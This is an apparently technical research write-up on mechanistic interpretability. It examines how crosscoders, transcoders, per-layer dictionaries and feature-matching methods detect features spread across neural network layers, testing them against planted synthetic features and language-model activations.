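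Zhuo and colleagues also tried fixing the number of active latents at ten per layer, which ensures that the later layers still have active latents. This raised the unexplained variance from 27.1% to 27.6% and lowered the replacement score from 0.617 to 0.577. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through latents and not through reconstruction errors. It can't detect skipped steps. The transcoder for the Boolean network has no reconstruction error, so it would score 1 even though it skips the second step.

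### Breaking the connection between layers

Lange and colleagues propose a causal test for telling joint computation from a computation in steps. The experimenter stops a later layer from reading what an earlier one wrote and checks whether the behaviour survives. In a network with two MLPs, $m_1$ and $m_2$, the normal output is

$$x+m_1(x)+m_2\big(x+m_1(x)\big),$$

and after the cut it is

$$x+m_1(x)+m_2(x).$$

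The first layer's contribution still reaches the output. Only the second layer no longer receives it.

In the Boolean network with the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the second layer now receives zeros in place of $e$ and $g$, so $i$ falls from 1 to ReLU(−1) = 0. This change shows that the second layer depends on the first. The cross-layer transcoder predicts that $i$ will stay at 1, so the cut also directly shows its error.

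A jointly computed feature gives the opposite result. In the distributed AND network from *Toy example of what I would consider pretty clear-cut cross-layer superposition*, both layers read only the original inputs, so the cut changes nothing, and the output for AB stays at 1 when A and B are on.

Simply deleting neurons would be less informative. Deleting the second layer's neuron in the Boolean network reduces $i$ from 1 to 0, and deleting the second layer's AB neuron reduces that output from 1 to 0.5. Each deletion lowers the output because each neuron contributes to it.

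Amplification is an intermediate case because the second layer depends on the first, as in the Boolean network, yet there is only one feature. If each layer normally adds 0.5, the cut leaves only the first layer's 0.5. Lange and colleagues would separate the two cases by direction, counting the earlier layer's output as a distinct intermediate feature if it is largely perpendicular to the later layer's output.

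| Computation | Output before the cut | Output after the cut | Do both layers write in the same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps (Boolean network) | 1 | 0 | No |
| Joint computation | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Amplification | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

They call a change of direction unambiguous evidence of several steps, which seems too strong. An MLP might pass a feature on in a new direction without changing its content, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that many MLPs do this. The cut and the direction would then both suggest two features, even though the two would fire on the same inputs. Comparing when the features fire would help. In the Boolean network, $e$ and $i$ are each active on four of the 16 inputs but together on only two, so they can't be the same feature in a new direction.

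The cut is easy to make in the toy model because the intermediate values have separate directions and zero is an ordinary value for them. In a language model, removing everything an earlier layer wrote would also remove unrelated information, and the later layer might fail for that reason alone. The experimenter therefore has to remove only the suspected intermediate feature, preferably by replacing its value with one from a similar input where the feature is absent. This requires knowing the feature's direction, which a cross-layer transcoder that skipped the feature can't provide. Per-layer transcoders are the natural place to look for it, as in the licence example.

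A single cut may also miss a dependence that runs through other layers. If layer 5 uses an intermediate result from layer 2, that result may also have been copied into another direction by layer 3 or 4, and cutting only the direct connection between layers 2 and 5 would leave the copy in place. Eight layers have 28 pairwise connections and 36 layers have 630, so testing every combination of cuts is impossible. A first experiment could plant a two-step computation in a network with three or four layers, once with such a copy and once without, and count how many connections must be cut before the output changes.

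## Does matching features layer by layer recover the planted structure?

A dictionary trained only on one layer's data can't merge features from different layers or skip a step between them. Training one dictionary per layer and linking the latents afterwards therefore avoids several errors that occur with crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. But the layer profile then depends on the links, so a wrong link can make a local feature look spread across layers or a copied feature look local.

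### Three ways to link latents

The method that takes the least compute compares decoder vectors and needs no data. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) take a latent from the residual stream after a layer and find its closest match by cosine similarity in each of three other dictionaries: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If the similarity is high only with the earlier stream, the layer seems to have passed the feature on; if it is high only with a module's output, the module seems to have created it. If both are high, the module probably processed an existing feature. If all three are low, cosine similarity doesn't show where the feature came from. The cut-off between high and low differs by layer. To follow a feature across more layers, Laptev and colleagues chain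 the links between neighbouring layers.

With planted features, the "processed" group would contain both jointly computed and amplified features, since both have one component in the stream and another in the MLP output.

SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead assigns every latent in one layer to exactly one latent in another. It also takes activation scales into account. Each latent $i$ has a JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$, and these thresholds grow with the residual stream. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder vector by its threshold and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. They call this folding. For decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$ of length 1, the squared distance after folding is

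$$\|\theta_i d_i-\theta_j d_j\|^2=\theta_i^2+\theta_j^2-2\,\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i,d_j).$$

SAE Match picks the assignment with the smallest total distance. Since every latent appears exactly once, the first two terms always add up to the same total, so the method in effect maximises the sum of cosines weighted by thresholds. (The full method includes the encoder weights too, but the decoder alone worked about as well.)

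The distance between a single pair of latents is harder to interpret. Two unrelated latents with thresholds of 0.1 and perpendicular directions have a distance of 0.02, while two latents with thresholds of 1 and a cosine of 0.95 have a distance of 0.10. A cut-off on distance could keep the unrelated pair and reject the nearly parallel one, so a cut-off on cosine is safer.

The third method compares when latents fire and ignores their directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed four measures for every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. One is the Pearson correlation of their activations. The others measure how often both fire when at least one does (Jaccard similarity), how often the later one fires when the earlier one does (sufficiency), and how often the earlier one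 fires when the later one does (necessity). The team also tried decoder cosine similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results.

When a match required a correlation of at least 0.95, a latent for panic could be followed through six layers. But more than half of the latents at each layer were classed as appearing or disappearing, and about 80% in later layers.

### One dictionary for every layer

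In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoid linking features across layers by training one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent then has the same direction at every layer but a separate activation at each. A crosscoder latent has a direction for each layer but only one activation shared across them, so it can't show that a feature is present from layer 2 on some tokens and only from layer 5 on others. A multi-layer autoencoder can.

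Lawson and colleagues found that, over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later layers.

To quantify this, they treated a latent's activations over the layers as a probability distribution and computed its variance. The variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of the latent's variance over all tokens. The calculated ratio would be 100% for a feature copied with equal strength through every layer, and about 60% for a feature that is equally likely to start at any layer and then stays. The measured values are far below both, so most of these latents do not seem to track persistent features.

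There are at least three possible reasons. A feature's direction may change across layers until the latent no longer fits it. A feature may also keep its strength while the stream grows, and so drop out of the 32 latents that the autoencoder allows at each layer. Both of these would be false locality. Finally, two different features may have similar directions at different layers and share a latent, which would be false spread.

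Lawson and colleagues used tuned lenses to test whether feature directions turn between layers. The lenses are linear maps, fitted in advance, that bring each layer's activations closer to the final layer's. The single-token share rose, but the overall picture stayed the same. The test doesn't rule out turning, because one matrix per layer can't undo a separate rotation for every feature when there are more features than dimensions. Planting the three cases separately would show which produces values as low as 1 to 10%.

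The variance is a poor measure of spread because a latent equally active at layers 1 and 4 has a variance of 2.25, while one equally active at all four layers has a variance of 1.25.

### Four planted cases

No published study seems to have tested any of these methods on features planted in several layers, so the following table gives predictions from new calculations. They assume that every feature fires on 5% of inputs, always with value 1, and that each layer's dictionary has learned its features exactly, apart from the split in the last row. The local features are in layers 1 and 2 so that methods that match neighbouring layers will compare them.

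| Planted case | Decoder cosine | Correlation of activations | Forced one-to-one assignment by decoder | Multi-layer autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a fixed direction | 1 | 1 | Correct | One latent, active at all layers |
| Copy that turns by 30 degrees per layer | 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for layers 1 and 4 | 1 | Correct for neighbours | Several latents, each active at one or two layers |
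| Two local features, together on 80% of their firings | 0 | 0.79 | May link them | Two latents, one layer each |
| Copy that layer 2's dictionary splits into two latents | 1 for both | 0.70 for each | Links only one of the two | Probably no split |

**Rotating copies.** Cosine matching fails on the rotating copy if it compares distant layers directly, but succeeds if it chains matches between neighbouring layers. The chain works only if every link is right. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, used a language model to judge whether matched latents in GPT-2 had similar meanings. With cosine matching, 66% of the pairs between layers 5 and 6 passed. Between layers 5 and 11, 20% of direct matches passed, but only 8% of chained ones did. Six independent links that are each right 66% of the time would give 8%,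 so accumulated errors are enough to explain the chained result.

The multi-layer autoencoder has to approximate the rotating copy with fixed directions. A latent that points halfway between the directions at layers 1 and 2 fits both with a cosine of 0.97 and leaves 7% of the feature's squared size unexplained. A second latent can cover layers 3 and 4 the same way, so one feature with a spread of 4 would look like two features with a spread of 2.

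The two local features that fire together have a higher correlation (0.79) than the split copy (0.70), so no cut-off can accept the copy and reject the local pair. A cut-off of 0.95 would reject both, and would accept a local pair only if the two features fired together on more than 95% of their firings. But it would also reject a true copy if one of the two latents missed a tenth of the firings, which lowers the correlation to just under 0.95. Some of the latents that Balcells and colleagues counted as disappearing may therefore be copies that the next dictionary learned imperfectly. They looked for the missing features in the next layer's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, but a feature that a neighbouring latent partly covers might not show up there.

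Cao and colleagues propose a more elaborate version of activation matching. They represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, take the model's activations for those tokens at one common layer, and measure the distance between the two latents' sets of activations. This method did better than cosine matching in nearly all of their comparisons using the language-model judge. But two latents that fire most strongly on the same tokens have a distance of zero, whatever their directions, so the method should also merge local features that fire together. The judge can't detect this error because it compares descriptions written from the tokens that activate each latent.

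Cosine matching looks much worse on Gemma-2-2B, with only 20% of neighbouring pairs accepted, compared with 59% for the paper's own method. But the Gemma dictionaries cover MLP outputs, while the GPT-2 ones cover the residual stream. A copied feature appears only once in MLP outputs, so many latents may have had no correct match.

Suppose layer 2's dictionary splits the French feature into one latent for French news and another for French fiction, both with the same direction as layer 1's French latent. Matching backwards by cosine links both to the French latent, because Laptev and colleagues allow several latents to share a predecessor. A one-to-one assignment links only one and makes the other look new. Necessity also works well here. It is 1 for both because the French latent fires whenever either of them does, although the correlation is only 0.70.

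A forced assignment pairs features that have no real match. Suppose layer 1 contains a local feature A and a copied feature C, and layer 2 contains a local feature B and the same C. The assignment correctly pairs the two latents for C, then pairs A with B because nothing else is left, even if A and B are perpendicular and never fire together. Across four layers with equally large dictionaries, every latent joins a chain through all four, so every feature appears to have a spread of 4. Balagansky and colleagues interpret a large distance as a sign that no similar feature exists, and they acknowledge that some features don't match one to one. Their assignment is therefore usable only with a cut-off on distance.

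All the linking methods count the layers where a feature appears but don't give its strength in each one. The planted feature that grows from 0.25 to 1 over four layers would count as present in all four, although its true spread is 2.5. The latents' average activations would give these strengths if all the decoder vectors have length 1.

### Chance matches and the unmatched option

A cut-off on cosine has to exceed what unrelated directions reach by accident. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. For a latent that picks the best of $n$ random directions, the expected cosine is roughly

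$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

With 2,048 directions, the formula gives 0.24 in 256 dimensions and 0.49 in 64. These values are slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives typical values of 0.21 and 0.41.

This is the chance level for one latent. Two dictionaries of 2,048 latents contain about four million pairs, so some pairs will exceed it by accident. Replacing $n$ with $n^2$ accounts for all the pairs and multiplies the chance level by $\sqrt2$, which gives 0.35 in 256 dimensions and 0.69 in 64. With these values as cut-offs, even one accidental match in the whole comparison would be unlikely. The rotating copy passes both cut-offs when neighbouring layers are compared. Two layers apart, its cosine is 0.5, which passes in 256 dimensions but fails in 64. A small toy model can therefore make cosine matching look worse than a larger one would.

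A one-to-one assignment can leave latents unmatched if the experimenter gives each latent a dummy partner with a similarity of half the cut-off. Leaving two latents unmatched then scores the same as linking them at exactly the cut-off, so the Hungarian algorithm only links pairs whose similarity exceeds it. With a cut-off of 0.35, A and B would both be left unmatched.

Trained decoder vectors aren't random. If latents in both layers mix in the same frequent feature, their cosines rise even when the features they mainly represent are unrelated. With planted data, the experimenter can get a better baseline than random vectors by generating layers with no features in common, training the dictionaries as usual and recording the best cosines. Shuffling the decoder vectors, as Chanin did for one of his control dictionaries, would not help, because the same set of vectors gives the same best match.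 For correlations, the experimenter could pair each layer's activations with those from different inputs. This keeps the chance overlap but removes any real co-firing, so the resulting baseline would be too low to protect against merging local features that fire together.

A low cosine also doesn't show that two latents are unconnected. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent in the stream after layer 7 and one in layer 8's MLP output together predict a latent in the stream after layer 8, and then deleted the MLP latent's contribution. Among the 38,125 cases where this had a strong effect, 88% had cosines below 0.7 for both links. In a less complete test on Gemma-3-4B, the share was 54%. But many of these later latents may be new features that the layer computed from the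 earlier ones. Not matching them as copies would then be correct, though cosine matching would still miss the causal connection.

Laptev and colleagues used a similar deletion test to support cosine matching. Removing a latent's closest predecessor switched the latent off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This is some evidence for the links, but the test partly measures the same thing as cosine similarity, because subtracting one direction from the residual stream also weakens anything that reads a similar direction, including a latent for a different feature.

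### The closest planted tests

The closest test of activation matching compares two networks instead of two layers. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair started from different random weights and arranged the features differently. The researchers then trained a TopK autoencoder with 64 latents on each network and matched latents across the pair by the correlation of their activations.

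With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all of the features, and the average correlation between matched latents approached the ideal value of 1. Matching neurons instead of latents gave a much lower average correlation. With only 8 neurons, matching latents gave a worse score than matching neurons, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

This supports the prediction that correlation can find copies whose directions have changed completely. It does not test for false spread, because the features fired independently and none belonged to only one network. Longon and colleagues calculate that a unit that mixes $n$ features equally correlates at only $1/\sqrt n$ with a unit for one of them, or 0.58 for three. By the same reasoning, activation matching would miss true copies if a dictionary mixed features because its L0 was too low.

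*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) has the nearest equivalent of a rotating copy for shared dictionaries. It plants the same concept in two modalities, with a different direction in each, and trains one autoencoder on both. One of its scores is the share of these pairs of directions that end up in a single latent. The same score would suit a multi-layer autoencoder, with layers in place of modalities. A high share would be a success for copied features but an error for local features that fire together.

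All of these tests depend on how well the separate dictionaries learn the features. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered almost none of the planted features. Even if the dictionaries at four layers each recovered half of the features independently, only 6% of the features copied through all four layers would have a complete chain. If they all recovered the same half, the share would be 50%. The real share is probably in between, because dictionaries tend to find the frequent features. In *Position* (2025), latents that fired more often also matched better between autoencoders trained independently on Pythia-160M. Rare copied features may therefore look local only because the dictionaries don't learn them reliably.

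A simple control is to train two dictionaries on the same layer with different random seeds and match their latents. If only 70% of the latents have a match within one layer, a rate of 65% between neighbouring layers is no evidence that many features disappeared. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that such comparisons report how many pairs pass a test on the model's output as well as how many have a high cosine. Synthetic activations have no model output to test, but the planted features make it possible to check directly how many matched pairs represent the same feature.

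## How far do results on planted features carry over to language models?

In most planted tests, each feature has one fixed direction per layer, the designer chooses which features fire together, and the noise is simple. The toy networks have two or three layers, and many of the dictionaries have about as many latents as features. Probably none of these conditions hold for language models.

Researchers have already found several ways in which language models differ from toy models with planted features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists features that need more than one dimension, along with the splitting, absorption and mixing described earlier.

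Features also interact inside MLPs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained a crosscoder on all the layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest latent accounted for only 30% of an MLP neuron's total input from all latents. A neuron therefore responds to many features, and removing one can change its response to the others. In the toy networks, only a few inputs are on at a time, so removing a feature affects the response to others less.

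The same crosscoder also did worse in later layers. Its reconstruction avoided over 90% of the damage that zeroing the activations would cause in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. The small dictionary may be part of the reason, since it had 1,536 latents, only twice the width of the residual stream. Still, a decoder norm at the last layer means little if the reconstruction there leaves out most of what the model uses.

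In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) study forgetting in a toy model, assuming that its features are linear and all known in advance. Their formal analysis covers a single layer. They conjecture that in deeper networks, a change in one layer has compounding effects on features in later layers, and their toy experiments fit this. If they are right, two-layer tests may understate how much profiles change in a thirty-layer model.

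### A dominant direction that toy data lack

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured the effect in ten models and found that a single direction contained 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

Many combinations of latents can reconstruct this direction equally well. One latent can point along it, or several can each point partly along it while their other components cancel. TopK sparsity favours neither solution, so each training run finds a different combination. These latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, but deleting one breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes it look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a run with another seed.

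Ordinary reconstruction scores don't reveal the problem. If the dominant direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}.$$

An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

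The tests on planted features did not reveal this. TopK did best on the features planted by Korznikov and colleagues, but it had the least reproducible important latents of the five designs that Delisle and Tan compared on GPT-2. Only 5.5% of them reappeared in another run, compared with 100% for ReLU with an L1 penalty. Reproducible latents can still be wrong, so this does not prove that the L1 design is better. The planted data lacked a direction that accounts for most of the variance, but a designer could easily add one. By calculation, a direction that is active on 1% of tokens, at 44 times the typical length of everything else, accounts for 95% of the variance.

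### What this means for decoder norms

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. Besides the copies of layer 12 described earlier, they paired layer 12 with layer 16, and layer 12 late in training with the same layer earlier in training. For layers 12 and 16, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents reappeared in another run when both layers shared one output scale, and 3.3% when each had its own. Letting each layer's dominant direction bypass the crosscoder raised this to 93.0%. Across all latents, the share that reappeared barely changed (72.7% without the bypass and 71.8% with it).

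This problem may therefore have little effect on a norm coherence averaged over a whole dictionary, but it can still distort the profiles of the most important latents, which researchers are likely to inspect first. Much of such a latent's norm may come from the dominant direction, which is present in both layers, so the latent would look spread whatever else it represents.

The distortion from rescaling, calculated earlier for an invented case, could be large in practice. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction contains 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. If the rest of the stream has the same overall size at layer 12 and the last layer, rescaling makes an unchanged feature look 3.6 to 3.9 times as strong at the last layer as at layer 12, and its norm coherence over the two layers falls from 2 to about 1.3. The scale should be computed from the activations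 after removing the dominant direction.

The sparsity rule had a large effect too. The table gives the share of latents with over 90% of their decoder norm in one of the two layers.

| Rule | Strength | Average active latents | Layer 12 only | Layer 16 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-of-norms | 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| L1-of-norms | 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| L1-of-norms | 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
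| L2-of-norms | all three | 104 to 3,045 | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | – | 64 | 0% | 0% |

From none to 28% of the latents look local, depending on the rule. Within L1-of-norms, a stronger penalty made fewer latents look local. This is surprising because the penalty shrinks small norms to zero, which should make more of them look local. Perhaps a strong penalty leaves fewer latents in use and favors those that reduce the error in both layers, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggested for pairs of models. The L1 and L2 figures come from one seed, and nobody knows how many features are actually local to either layer.

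### Checking a benchmark against planted features

Chanin's audit is an example of testing a measure against known features. He ranked 35 dictionaries by their benchmark scores and by how well they matched the planted directions (MCC), then correlated the two rankings. He also applied the benchmarks to dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B at successive points in training, because scores on a sound benchmark should improve as training proceeds.

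The table covers three of the benchmarks. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents identify a concept. Targeted perturbation deletes the latents tied to one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to recognise. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents to remove an unwanted association from a classifier.

| Benchmark | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Score on Gemma-2-2B during training |
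|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | Rose |
| Targeted perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | Rose |
| Targeted perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | Fell |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | Fell for two of four dictionaries |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | Fell |

Sparse probing did well in both checks, on planted features and on a language model, while spurious correlation removal with 500 latents did poorly in both. The checks gave conflicting results for targeted perturbation, so results on planted features did not fully predict results on a language model. The planted-feature result for targeted perturbation is itself ambiguous, because the benchmark's correlation with F1 was −0.49 with 500 latents. Chanin recommends avoiding both deletion benchmarks. He found a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets the most reliable, though it also had difficulty separating similar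 dictionaries.

The results also changed with the generator. For spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, the correlation among trained dictionaries rose from 0.65 to 0.90 when feature values varied more, and fell to −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers these differences too large to come from the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained dictionaries, and the correlation between unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so part of the differences may be chance. Researchers should still test a measure of spread on several generators before accepting it.

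One of his controls, shuffling a dictionary's decoder vectors, is also useful for spread measures. It left the sparse probing score unchanged because that benchmark uses only the encoder. It would also leave functional coherence unchanged, and shuffling the encoder instead would leave norm coherence unchanged. So neither measure alone can show that a latent writes the feature it reads.

### Tests between toy data and language models

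An experimenter can record a language model's activations and add features with chosen layer profiles. The background is then realistic, and the layer profiles of the added features are known. No published study seems to have tested spread measures this way. Delisle and Tan's test on identical copies comes close, since every feature must be equally strong in both copies. Even L1-of-norms correctly produced no exclusive latents in that test.

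Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted words instead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they inserted a few tokens associated with supposed reasoning latents into text without reasoning, and in many of their 22 configurations, 45 to 90% of the latents fired. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses a related method, composing whole activations from an autoencoder's latents.

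The planted features have to be strong enough to affect training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance outside the dominant direction accounts for only about 0.001% of the total variance.

A harder version adds the feature at one layer while the model is running, so that later layers can erase, amplify or turn it. Running the model with and without the addition gives the change at every layer:

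$$\Delta^\ell(x) = a^\ell_{\text{with}}(x) - a^\ell_{\text{without}}(x).$$

The length of $\Delta^\ell$ is a layer profile that requires no dictionary. But $\Delta^\ell$ also includes anything the model computes from the feature, so the experimenter has to check its direction too.

An experimenter can test how much false spread a measure shows by shuffling the inputs between layers, so that layer 1's activations on one token are paired with layer 2's on another. Each layer keeps its own features and their frequencies, but nothing links them across layers, so any spread measured is false. In the mock-up by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that fired independently in the two models appeared as exclusive latents.

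Literature searches found no such test on the layers of a language model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* used a related control that shuffles the matches between latents instead of the inputs. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed the paper's test, but 208 of 512 strong matches at one layer also failed, so outperforming a shuffled baseline doesn't make every match correct.

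Shuffling also makes the crosscoder's task harder. A feature copied through eight layers becomes eight separate features, so the crosscoder may need up to eight times as many latents, with eight times as many active. If the experimenter changes neither number, the shortage will add false spread to the baseline. A milder shuffle would pair activations for the same word in different texts. Any remaining spread would come from the word itself, not its context.

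In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained per-layer autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. In the larger models, automatic explanations of the latents were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. But in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

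Nobody seems to have applied a spread measure to a random transformer, but a calculation suggests that the result would be high. Leave out attention, so that each token's vector depends only on the token. Its embedding has length 1, and each of eight random MLPs adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5. A latent for this token has the decoder norm

$$N_\ell = \sqrt{1+0.25\,\ell},$$

which grows from 1.12 to 1.73. The norm coherence is 6.7, or 8 after rescaling each layer. The latent's direction drifts too, with a cosine of 0.65 between the first and last layers.

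This spread is real, because the token is represented at every layer. But an untrained network could produce gradually changing norms and drifting directions like those Lindsey and colleagues found, and a norm coherence close to what Demou and colleagues measured. Only a difference from an untrained network would show what training adds.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

If a measure makes no mistakes on 100 planted local features, its error rate on features from the same generator is probably below 3%. This bound does not apply to a language model, whose features come from an unknown process. Chanin acknowledges the same limitation for the benchmarks that passed his checks.

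Failing an easy planted case is more informative than passing one. A failure removes the general reason to trust the measure, so anyone who still uses it has to show that the cause of the failure is absent from their model. Before drawing this conclusion, the experimenter needs to check that the failure wasn't caused by a badly trained dictionary, for example by testing the measure on a hand-built perfect crosscoder.

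In one case, tests on language models supported a warning from planted features. Korznikov and colleagues found that most of their dictionaries failed on synthetic data. They then trained others on real activations, constraining either the directions or the firing patterns to random values. These scored about as well as fully trained dictionaries on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

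A method may fail on a toy model because the toy has too few possible inputs, as with the lookup table in the Boolean network. This explanation is reasonable for errors that rely on memorising inputs, at least where no input is very common, because a crosscoder with 16,384 latents and 500 million training tokens has only one latent for about every 30,000 tokens.

There is much less reason to expect errors that come from the training objective to fade as the toy model grows than there is for memorisation errors. The L2-of-norms penalty is lower when two local features that fire together are merged, however many other inputs exist. Enlarging the toy model step by step would distinguish the two kinds of error, since only memorisation errors should fade.

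Small toy models can also make a method look better than it is. Korznikov and colleagues criticise earlier synthetic tests for using dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions. Their own test, which most designs failed, used 32 times as many latents as dimensions. Heap and colleagues found a similar effect in transformers, where explanation scores separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones.
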